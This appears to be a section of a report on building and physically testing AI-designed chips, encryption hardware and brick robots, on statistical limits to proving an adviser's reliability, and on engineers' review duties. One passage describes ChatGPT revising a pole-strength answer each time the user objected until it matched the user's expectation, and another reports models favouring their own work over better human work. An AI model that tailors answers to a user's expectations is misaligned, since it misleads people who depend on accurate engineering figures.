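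## Building the designs and testing them, 2023 to 2026

A physical test includes whatever the simulator left out. Surfaces slip, parts come out slightly the wrong size, people assemble them a little crookedly, and joints loosen with use. These effects can change the result even if the testers didn't anticipate them.

### Chips written in conversation

In an early case, Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Chip-Chat*, paired an experienced engineer with GPT-4 to design a processor. GPT-4 wrote all the code describing the circuits. The engineer sent 125 messages, made the model redo 65 replies, and wrote the tests because GPT-4 repeatedly failed to produce usable ones. The team tested all 24 of the processor's instructions in simulation and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture, and sent the design to be made as a permanent chip.

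All of those tests used stand-ins for the finished chip. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, announced in *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”* that a related processor by the team, QTcore-C1, had since been manufactured. The announcement gives no test results for QTcore-C1, so it is evidence that a factory could make the design, but not that the processor worked.

*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a student competition that reached a similar stage. Eleven designs passed sign-off, the last software checks before manufacture. The two best had no violations of the factory's layout rules and no mismatches between layout and circuit. The students used a language model to write and revise the code, and simulators and other checking software to determine whether each revision was acceptable.

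### An encryption circuit that passed its standard tests

In *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) went further and ran their circuit on a real FPGA. Claude models did most of the design work over six months, and a person reviewed everything before it reached the simulator or the board.

One job of the circuit is to sign messages. It generates a candidate signature, checks that none of the numbers in it is too large, and tries again if one is. The usual acceptance test runs a fixed set of messages and compares the results with known answers. The circuit passed this test despite a serious fault. Its memory delivered the last one or two numbers in each group of 256 after the circuit had accepted or rejected the candidate. For one kind of message, the only oversized number in the fifth candidate was one of these late numbers, so the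 circuit accepted that candidate instead of continuing to the eighth, and the signature was invalid.

None of the fixed messages led to that situation. Park and colleagues found the fault by signing random messages and comparing every result with a reference program. After the repair, they ran 301,343 such signings without a mismatch. The fault was in the design, so simulating the right message might also have exposed it. Running the circuit on hardware made it practical to try hundreds of thousands of messages without knowing in advance which one would reveal the fault.

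A test program can also hide a fault. In the same project, a leftover command survived a reset and blocked about one data transfer in 20. Nobody noticed for weeks because the test program recovered automatically each time.

The models completed 71.6% of the 232 tasks the team logged. The rate was 85% for documentation, but only 53% for fitting the design onto the chip and 50% for getting the hardware to run. In ten cases, a model confidently gave a wrong diagnosis. Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to missing information, because a model can read a document but cannot see a signal inside a chip unless somebody records it. The hardware tasks may instead have simply been harder, and one project isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

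### Robots that passed in simulation

Robots made from plastic bricks are cheap enough to build in larger numbers. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to design robots that could cross ten obstacles, including a ramp, a gap, a rope and a wall. Each obstacle had three levels of difficulty. The agents could use 131 types of part, and when they failed with those, they could add one 3D-printed part of their own design. They also wrote each robot's program, a list of timed motor commands. The robots had no sensors, so one that slipped could not correct itself.

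To pass in simulation, a robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright for five seconds in three runs. One run went as planned, one started 1 mm off-centre, and one sent the commands 50 milliseconds late. The researchers then built the robot by hand and filmed up to three tries on a physical copy of the course, where it needed only one success to pass.

The agents simulated 12,774 distinct robots. The researchers built 135, which took about 13,000 pieces and an estimated 240 hours. They used 26 to improve the simulator. Another 87 were entries in the main test, four were meant to cross every obstacle, and 18 were redesigns of robots that had failed.

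The first simulator used estimates and published data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart, gears lifted away from each other, and loads shifted on slopes.

One of the agents, Claude Opus 5.5, then revised the simulator. It asked the researchers for simple measurements. For instance, when they tilted a course board, a plain brick began to slide at 23°, which gives a friction coefficient of tan 23° = 0.42. In the simulator, a pin could resist a twist of 24.5 N·mm, but the real pin held only about 4.5 N·mm. Opus 5.5 also compared films of the robots with simulations of the same runs and added missing effects, so that joints could peel apart, gears could slip and the battery's output could sag under load. Slipping gears explained why the motor had whined on some real robots while the wheels stood still.

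The revised simulator predicted the right outcome for 35 of 38 filmed runs. That figure overstates its accuracy, because Opus 5.5 had fitted the simulator to 28 of those runs and used the other ten to decide which changes to keep. The main test is better evidence because its designs were made after the fitting. The table leaves out one robot that the researchers filmed even though its agent had not passed the task.

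| Difficulty | Robots that passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| Level 2 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Level 3 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 86 | 57 | 66% |

The rise from 0 of 15 to 57 of 86 is too large to be luck, but the two groups contain different designs, so better robots may explain some of the rise. The fall at level 3 matters more to someone with an unusual job. The simulator was least reliable on the hardest courses, where the agents also passed least often.

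Requiring only one success in three tries probably made little difference. At levels 1 and 2, robots crossed on 127 of 188 tries, or 68%. If every robot had that same chance on each try, about 97% would have crossed at least once in three tries, but only 73% did. Most robots therefore either crossed nearly every time or never crossed, which suggests that failures came from faults in particular robots rather than bad luck.

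### Design, simulator or build

The failed robots mostly stalled at an edge, fell off, tipped over or hung under the rope. Nehme and colleagues trace this to problems in the build, such as uneven assembly and gears fitted too tightly, and in the simulator, which treated every part as rigid although real frames flex. The simulated courses also differed slightly from the real ones. Timing mattered too, because a robot that follows a fixed list of commands cannot wait for a wheel to catch up.

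The researchers built each design only once. When a robot failed, they could look for the cause on film, but they had no second copy to test whether the fault was in the design or in that particular build.

Robots with more pieces gave the builders more chances to make mistakes. The median design that passed in simulation had 114 pieces, while the simplest robot to pass the same task typically needed only about 38% as many. When a robot that crossed its course was paired at random with one that failed, the one that crossed had fewer pieces about two-thirds of the time. This may be partly because harder courses tend to need bigger robots. But the agents had no reason to keep a robot simple unless lightness was part of the task, and no task rewarded easy assembly.

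### One robot from pass to failure to redesign

For the bumps at level 2, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels to climb over a row of round plastic rods. The robot crossed them in simulation, but on the real course its wheels reached a rod and spun against it.

Opus 5.5 received the film, the simulation and tools for viewing both at matching moments. It concluded that the simulator gave hard plastic too much grip on the rods, and lowered the friction coefficient from 0.387 to 0.30. This reduced the maximum pull of a wheel pressed against a rod with a given force by 22%. Plastic with the first coefficient would stay put on a 21° slope, while plastic with the second would slide at 17°.

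With the new value, the robot got stuck in simulation too. Opus 5.5 then replaced the drive with "whegs", rotating legs that hook over an obstacle instead of rolling up it like a wheel. The whegs were turned by a worm gear, a screw that trades speed for turning force. The redesign had to pass the usual three runs, and at least three of five more with random changes to motor speed, torque and starting position, before the researchers built it. The finished robot crossed the real bumps.

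Nehme and colleagues put every failure at levels 1 and 2 through the same process.

| Agent | Passed in simulation, all levels (of 30) | Crossed for real, all levels | Real crossings at levels 1 and 2, before redesign | After redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 15 | 12 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 | 15 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 14 | 12 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
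| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 11 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| All | 86 | 57 | 49 of 67 | 62 of 67 |

Opus 5.5 had the most passes in simulation, while Astra had the most real crossings. Both leads are small, and each agent attempted each task once, but the ranking of two models can evidently depend on whether anyone builds their designs. Opus 5.5 had also tuned the simulator before competing in it. Its robots held up no better in reality than the others, so there is no sign that the tuning improved its real-world results.

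After one round of redesign, 93% of robots crossed their courses, up from 73%. Corrections to the simulator explain an unknown part of that gain, but Nehme and colleagues attribute most of it to agents watching the robot fail and changing it. In all seven cases where a robot had got partway and the agent replaced its mechanism, the replacement crossed. The 93% also reflects second attempts on courses where the agent had already seen its robot fail, so the first-attempt figures are the better guide for a new design on a new course.

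### Cables that pass through solid parts

A simulator can also allow designs that nobody could make. In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to design continuum robots, whose flexible arms bend when motors pull cables inside them. They generated 15 designs for each of 14 tasks. About 96% were valid robots in the simulator, and about 27% completed their task there after a standard round of training.

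The researchers then chose three gripper designs that had done well and built them with 3D-printed parts. The three robots performed the same tasks as in simulation, and their motions looked similar. Chen and colleagues compared the motions by eye and report no measured forces or success rates.

Other designs that did well in simulation could not be built. A simulated cable could run straight between attachment points through any part of the body, whereas a real cable must go around. Simulated motors could have enormous gear ratios without added size, weight or heat, so some delivered more power for their size than almost any real motor. The three grippers avoided the motor problem because their tasks included a large base with room for motors.

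Three successes out of three do not establish the method's success rate, because Chen and colleagues picked strong performers from tasks in which construction was relatively easy. The grippers do show that the method can produce a working robot.

### Predicting a prototype before anyone builds it

In *Predictive Prototyping*, Yong and Camburn (2026) tested whether a language model could predict what a team would learn from building a prototype. They took 12 designs that other people had already built, from a hand-pumped emergency light to an electric go-kart, and recorded the cost and performance of each. GPT-4o received a picture and a short description of each design and made 30 estimates. In a second version, it could also search more than 20,000 do-it-yourself projects from the website Instructables. Thirty people from industry, with an average of 5.2 years' experience, estimated the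 same quantities.

| Estimator | Cost error, single estimates | Cost error, 30 combined | Performance error, single estimates | Performance error, 30 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 45% | 109% | 86% |
| GPT-4o with project search | 20% | 12% | 33% | 22% |
| Industry experts | 194% | 85% | 385% | 211% |

Access to past projects helped GPT-4o a great deal, plausibly because project pages often list parts and prices. But the test may have been too easy. The 12 designs came from published projects and papers, so some of them might have been in GPT-4o's training data or search results.

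The experts' figures may also overstate how inaccurate they were. Some experts mistook a $42.88 model rocket for a real space rocket. The error measure for single estimates squares each miss before averaging, so a few answers like that can account for most of the error. Yong and Camburn used a different measure for the combined estimates, which never gives a larger error for the same data, so part of the apparent gain from combining 30 answers may come from the change of measure.

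GPT-4o with project search suggested adding thin internal vanes to a hair-dryer nozzle and predicted 10% to 15% more airflow. The researchers printed a nozzle with the vanes and measured an average gain of 10% across five distances. At 5 cm from the outlet, the gain was only 5%, from 11.8 to 12.4 metres per second.

The model had also predicted a 6% to 12% improvement in noise, and the researchers measured 3%. Percentages of decibel readings are hard to interpret because the scale is logarithmic. Three percent of the original nozzle's 77.3 dB is about 2.3 dB, which corresponds to roughly 40% less sound power, though a listener would call the change slight. An engineer checking the forecast would first have to establish whether its percentages referred to decibels, sound power or perceived loudness.

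A forecast like this can help a team choose which of several ideas to build first. It is based on how similar objects turned out, so it is a poor way to find a fault that only the new object has.

### What building only the passes leaves out

Nehme and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as the probability that a robot that passed in simulation fails in reality. For their 86 robots, it was 29/86, or 34%. This figure excludes the opposite error, in which a simulator rejects a robot that would have worked.

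Suppose a simulator passes 40 of 100 designs, and 26 of those work when built. The measured success rate is 65% whether none of the 60 rejected designs would have worked or 12 would have. In the second case, the simulator has rejected 12 of the 38 good designs, but nobody will find out because the rejected designs are never built.

A simulator can improve its measured record by becoming too strict. If it passed only the sturdiest robots, nearly all of them would cross the real course, but many lighter or cleverer robots would never be tested there. The redesign rounds in *RoboBuilder* push the simulator toward this strictness. The rules allowed a correction only if it made a robot that had failed on the real course fail in simulation too. Rejected robots never ran on the real course, so there was no way to identify and correct a wrongful rejection.

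The four robots meant to cross all ten obstacles are an exception. The researchers ran each of them on every course, including those it had failed in simulation. Together, the robots made 19 of the 40 possible crossings in simulation. Two of the four crossed one more obstacle in reality than in simulation, so at least two of the 21 simulated failures were wrong. Both may have been close calls, because one robot also crossed the bumps in simulation when the researchers scored it again, and the other had failed only when its commands came 50 milliseconds late. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that wrong rejections happen. Building and testing a random sample of rejected designs would measure how often.

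The researchers also did not build most of the robots that passed. Of the agents' designs, 2,142 crossed in at least one simulation, but the main test covers only those submitted for the basic crossing tasks. In separate tasks, agents made their robots lighter or faster, cutting the typical weight to between 52% and 70% of the original. These designs depend most heavily on the simulator, because removing every part that a robot doesn't need in simulation leaves no margin if the simulation is slightly wrong. The one lightened robot that the researchers filmed failed on the real course. Yet half of the benchmark's overall score comes from these unbuilt designs, and they are a large part of why Opus 5.5 ranks first.

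### From plastic bricks to bridges

Everything in these tests was small, and most of it was cheap to break, but some effects matter only in larger structures. Doubling every dimension of a structure multiplies its weight by eight but the area carrying that weight by only four, so the stress from its own weight doubles. In the 6 m floor beam, that stress is about 5 MPa, small enough to ignore. In a beam ten times as large in every dimension, it would be about 46 MPa, a sixth of the steel's yield stress. A test on the small beam would not show that self-weight could become a problem.

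A failed try also has less serious consequences for a brick robot than for a bridge. If the robot loses a wheel, the builders press it back on and film another try, and the robot counts as a success if it crosses once. That standard would be unacceptable for a bridge. Because the builders repaired broken parts between tries, the results provide little information about wear. Nehme and colleagues write that full-size machines would need much stronger checks than their small, slow, battery-powered robots.

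Some of the lessons should still apply to larger structures. Friction, loose joints and uneven assembly affect steel as well as plastic, and a simulator based on catalogue values will get some of them wrong. But the 66% figure comes from tests of brick robots on ten courses, so it is no basis for estimating how many simulated bridges or chemical plants would work, and nobody can build 86 of those to find out.

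## Rare failures, slow failures and review by engineers

An engineer can ask a language model 86 questions about bridges in an afternoon, but cannot build 86 bridges to test its advice. If all the answers are right, they put an upper limit on the model's plausible error rate. This limit is easy to calculate and higher than many people expect.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model gives bad advice with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent. The chance of n good answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, a run of 30 good answers would happen only 4% of the time, so a tester who sees such a run has some reason to think p is lower. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a 5% chance:

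(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The two models that rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks could therefore still miss up to 4.2% of such requests. A model that missed one in 50 would reject all 70 about a quarter of the time. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a tester would then need about 47,000 trials to support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

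Dependence between trials weakens the evidence further. Suppose 300 test beams come from ten templates, and the model handles each template either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The test then amounts to ten trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%. The calculation also assumes that later requests resemble the test, so results for floor beams give no bound for a stadium roof. Finally, it assumes that the tester recognises every bad answer, but a tester who forgot about deflection would count the IPE 220 as a success.

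### The target for a building

Engineers aim for much lower failure rates in buildings. EN 1990, the Eurocode on the basis of structural design, expresses its target as a reliability index, β. Take a beam whose strength averages 20 kN/m, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5. The heaviest load it will meet in 50 years averages 10.5 kN/m, with a standard deviation of 2. The reserve between strength and load averages 9.5 kN/m, and its standard deviation is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. The index is the average reserve divided by its spread:

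β = 9.5 / 2.5 = 3.8

This is the Eurocode target over 50 years for ordinary buildings such as homes and offices. If the reserve follows a bell curve, it has about a 7 in 100,000 chance of falling below zero. Showing a rate that low by testing alone would take more than 40,000 trials without a failure.

A structure's failure probability and a model's rate of bad advice are different quantities, though. One is the chance that a building fails within 50 years, and the other is the share of replies that contain a serious mistake. Most mistakes never bring anything down, because somebody notices them or the structure has strength to spare. The extra failure probability from a model's mistakes is roughly

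a × m × h

where a is the share of designs in which the model makes a serious mistake, m is the share of those mistakes that reviewers miss, and h is the chance that a missed mistake leads to failure within 50 years. If a is 1 in 1,000 and m and h are both 1 in 10, the model adds 1 in 100,000 to the 7 in 100,000. If a is 1 in 100, it adds 10 in 100,000 and more than doubles the total.

This is added separately because the Eurocode figure covers variation in loads and materials but not human error, just as the aircraft safety factor does not cover faulty calculations. A firm could use about 3,000 questions to test whether a is below 1 in 1,000. The earlier tests of models do not estimate m, which depends on the people who check the work.

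### The limits of testing software

Aviation engineers faced this problem with flight-control programs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

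Developers had hoped to shorten this testing by tracking how a program improves as they remove its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

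Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would then fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%. Knight and Leveson had tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

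A firm that uses a second language model to check the first also relies on the two making different mistakes. Models are trained on much of the same text, so both may use the same wrong formula or overlook deflection. Their agreement is useful evidence, but multiplying their error rates could underestimate how often both are wrong.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. About 16 months of testing could show that a program meets the aviation target if it gets one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Some engineering advice comes close to this case. Claude Opus 5 would take about 12 days to answer 30,000 feasibility questions at the pace it answered Yang and Wang's, and a program could grade the replies.

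No such program exists for an unusual bridge. If an engineer needed an hour to grade each reply, grading 30,000 would take about 17 years. The developer would have replaced the model long before then, and the count would have to start again. A model's record may become outdated even if its name stays the same, as Opus 5's sudden drop in rejections showed.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is hard. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

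### Why experience in the field teaches slowly

Mistakes in a building's design may take decades to show, whereas the brick robots in RoboBuilder failed on film within minutes. For many welded steel parts, fatigue life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress in each load cycle. If the true stress is 25% higher than the model calculated, the part lasts 1/1.25³ as long, or about half. A footbridge meant to stand for 100 years would pass every test on its opening day but develop cracks after about 51 years.

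Corrosion can hide a mistake in the same way. A tank wall with 2 mm to spare lasts 20 years if it loses 0.1 mm a year and 10 years if it loses 0.2 mm. Unless someone measures the walls, tanks corroding at these two rates look alike for most of a decade.

Even when the outcome is known, it may be weak evidence about the advice, because engineers and contractors change designs before anyone builds them. If a model recommends the IPE 220 and an engineer replaces it with an IPE 240 without reporting the change, the floor performs well even though the advice was infeasible. A failure is just as hard to attribute when three firms have altered the drawings. To learn from either outcome, a firm would need to record the model, its exact reply and every later change.

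Failures can also share a cause. ICE, the UK's Institution of Civil Engineers, describes a 2016 case in which a building control officer kept seeing the same calculation error and traced it to a flaw in design software. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (April 2026) describes wrong data for a steel section in an analysis program. Neither case involved AI, but a widely used language model that tends to make a particular mistake could repeat it in hundreds of designs. Years of good service from the first dozen would be little reassurance if none had yet been subjected to the load that exposes the mistake.

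CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) exists partly because people keep near misses to themselves. A professional who reports a problem may upset colleagues, lose a client or alarm an insurer. CROSS therefore removes identifying details from reports before publishing them. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) credits this method to NASA's work on aviation safety.

The scheme published more than 1,000 reports in its first twenty years, according to *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025). One describes a house where a concrete slab had to carry walls that did not line up with those below. To save time, the designer modelled the masonry walls as thin concrete ones. The software treated them as stiff beams that helped to carry the load, so it underestimated how much the slab would sag and how much steel reinforcement it needed. The finished slab had less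 than half the reinforcement it needed, and it cracked. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation, and no independent engineer had reviewed the model.

That case closely resembles the silent repairs in Yang and Wang's tests, because a changed assumption made the structure appear to work. But voluntary reports are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar mistakes went unreported, or how many slabs engineers designed in the same way without trouble.

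### Failures traced to AI advice

There is no well-sourced public account yet of a professionally engineered structure failing because of a language model's advice. Because reporting is delayed and incomplete, the lack of such accounts is weak evidence that these failures are not happening.

The best-documented case is a climbing course built in a back garden for a child's birthday party in May 2023, which Kiers (2026) describes in *A Forensic Analysis of LLM Math Errors*. Kiers, who is not an engineer, had asked ChatGPT how much sideways pull the steel poles could take. The answers ranged from about 43 pounds to 51,857 pounds, and the poles bent almost as soon as people used them.

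The stress in a bent pipe depends on the distance from its centre to its outer surface, which was 1.44 inches for this pipe. In calculating the largest figure, ChatGPT instead used the wall thickness, 0.20 inches, which overstated the strength sevenfold. It also used a wrong second moment of area. In another exchange, it gave 3,203 pounds, using a formula for a column loaded from above, although a rope would pull these poles sideways.

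Kiers accepted that figure after dismissing 43 pounds as too low. Kiers later calculated that an ideal 7-foot pole of the smaller size would begin to yield at 140 to 194 pounds, so 43 pounds was also wrong. But it erred on the safe side, and swinging children and a base that gives a little would have used up much of the margin. Each time an answer looked too weak, Kiers objected and ChatGPT tried something else, so the conversation could end only at a number that matched what Kiers expected.

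This is one amateur's account of a 2023 model, and current models are far better at such a calculation. The reviewer's part in the failure is less dated. Kiers had the safest answer on the screen but did not know enough to recognise it.

### Checks that do not depend on the adviser

Engineering has always allowed for advisers' mistakes. Design codes fix the loads and limits in advance, so that each engineer does not have to choose them. Safety factors cover ordinary variation in loads and materials. An independent engineer then checks the calculations, ideally by another method. According to STRUCTURE magazine, engineers now use hand calculations mainly to spot-check computer results. Even a crude check can catch a large error. The designer of the cracked slab was wrong by a factor of more than two, which a rough one-page calculation could have exposed.

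A licensed engineer also takes personal responsibility for a design by signing and sealing it. In an August 2025 *Final Order*, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers fined an engineer $1,000, plus costs, for sealing deficient structural documents for a house renovation. The board also restricted the engineer from structural work and will review their structural projects after a 16-hour exam. The case had no reported connection with AI, but the same rule would apply to an engineer who sealed a design containing a model's mistake.

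### What professional bodies ask for

The main professional bodies agree that engineers keep this responsibility when they use AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers took this position in *Policy Statement 573* (2024), on the grounds that AI cannot be accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. NCEES, the council that runs the FE and PE exams, adopted a position statement in 2025 that asks engineers to check AI results independently before using them, to document the methods and assumptions, and not to use AI for work outside their competence.

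These statements are mostly guidance. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the NCEES statement to the state's engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not adopted the statement as law or rule. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors went further in 2025 and applied its existing rules to AI. Its guidelines require an engineer who uses AI to keep "responsible charge over all aspects of the work".

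The requirement that an engineer be in "responsible charge" could be a problem for anyone who wants a model to produce a finished design and an engineer to approve it. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires the engineer to take part from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. *Understanding ‘Responsible Charge’ in Engineering*, a guide from the training company PDH-Pro, says that only reviewing finished drawings is not enough. An engineer using a model could probably meet the standard by setting the limits, questioning the assumptions and directing each revision, but probably not by receiving 40 pages of calculations on a Friday and signing them on Monday.

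NSPE also wants people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Some of the responsibility would then fall on people who can change the model, whereas an engineer at a design firm can only check its output.

*Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026), written for the federation Engineers Europe, recommends matching the checks to the possible harm. Tidying a text needs a basic review, while work that affects design decisions or safety needs formal verification and validation, a trail back to the source data, and independent review. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* treats review by a senior engineer as the main safeguard against a faulty AI design. It also recommends a channel for reporting concerns, a way to shut down unsafe tools and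 a way to find other projects with the same error, which would help when failures share a cause.

The same guidance suggests that the most junior engineers not use these tools until they can do the work themselves. If a firm has a model do its beginners' calculations, in fifteen years it may have nobody who can check the model's work.

### Whether people notice wrong answers

All of these positions depend on a competent person noticing the mistake. Responsibility gives that person a reason to look but doesn't guarantee that they will. Looking up a legal citation is much easier than checking a finite-element model, yet *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) describes a lawyer who cited four cases in a brief to the US Tax Court. The court found that three of the citations appeared to come from AI and not from real cases.

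Experiments in other professions give some idea of how often people miss errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), programmers read ChatGPT's answers to real programming questions. They overlooked wrong information 39% of the time, and many liked the answers for being thorough and well written. The study had only 12 participants, so the figure is rough.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 758 management consultants. One task was a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The consultants had the skill to solve the problem, but the model's answer misled some of them.

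Neither study tested engineers checking a structure, and both used models from several years ago. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their work may not be easier to review. A reviewer who has approved 500 good calculations in a row has little practice at finding a bad one, and may be less alert than a reviewer who finds an error in every third calculation. The remaining mistakes are also likely to be less obvious.

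### Expert grading of professional work

Experts also differ when they grade work deliberately. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The tasks came from 44 occupations, including mechanical and industrial engineering. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons, and later models have done better.

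Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, since the graders were choosing the better piece of work, not certifying that it was safe. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. A tidy report that recommends the IPE 220 might win such a comparison against a plain one that recommends the IPE 240. The results are good evidence that models can produce professional-looking work of real value, but they are of little use for judging the risk of rare, dangerous mistakes.

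*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, tested six recent models against a stricter standard, using tasks from Epoch's own work. Staff graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

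Epoch's tasks were research and analysis, so the scores don't carry over to beam design. But the models favored their own output over better work by people. A firm that uses a model to grade the same model's designs should expect some of the same bias.

### Comparing a model's constraints with an expert's

Reviewers can check a list of stated constraints more easily than a finished design. In *Assistants, Not Architects*, Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model writes such a list. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to specify what each of 11 software systems and five kinds of data-centre hardware does, requires and cannot work with, and to give a reference for every statement. They then compared its specifications with a human expert's.

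The model's specifications were all correct for hardware, where manufacturers publish data sheets. Sahu and colleagues report a 43% failure rate for software, and their detailed counts show 20 wrong properties out of 45, or about 44%.

| Property of a software system | Count | Effect on a design that relies on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Model and expert agree | 11 | None |
| Model is wrong | 20 | May rule out a good design or permit a bad one |
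| Model is right, expert left it out | 14 | Adds a constraint the expert missed |
| Expert has it, model left it out | 22 | May permit a design that cannot work |

In one case, the model stated that two common programs, Linkerd and Docker, cannot work together. It had generalised from an obscure conflict between one version of each. A solver given this rule would reject every design that combines them and might report that no feasible design exists. The reference behind the statement was real. When the researchers followed up the properties that the model got wrong, they found sources that were poor or gave only part of the information, so a reviewer who only confirmed that each reference existed would have caught none of these errors.

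The expert's list had gaps too, since the model found 14 correct properties that were not on it. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate catches, and the same method gives a rough idea of what both lists missed. The expert's matched and unmatched properties come to 33, the model's correct ones to 25, and 11 are on both lists. If the two searches were independent, the total would be

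33 × 25 / 11 = 75

The two lists together contain 47 properties, which would leave 28 that neither found. This estimate is crude, because the expert may have left out some properties as unimportant and the two searches were surely not independent. If both tended to find the prominent properties, the true number missed would be higher. Still, an overlap of only 11 is a good reason not to treat either list as complete.

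The result comes from one expert and a model that newer ones have surpassed. Sahu and colleagues had the expert correct the model's specifications before a solver used them. This is a sensible division of labour, but it takes up expert time, which the model was supposed to save.

### Measuring a firm's own reviewers

A firm can plant mistakes in calculations to measure how many its reviewers miss. It could take calculations it knows are sound, change a support condition in one, delete the deflection check from another, and send them for review among the ordinary work. The planted mistakes should resemble those that models make and be presented in the same fluent prose, because reviewers who are good at spotting clerical errors may still miss omissions. Someone must also track the altered files and withdraw them before they reach a client.

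The arithmetic for clean records also applies to people. Reviewers who catch all 30 planted mistakes could still miss up to 9.5% of similar mistakes. If planted mistakes are much more common than real ones, reviewers may also become more watchful than usual, which would inflate the measured catch rate.
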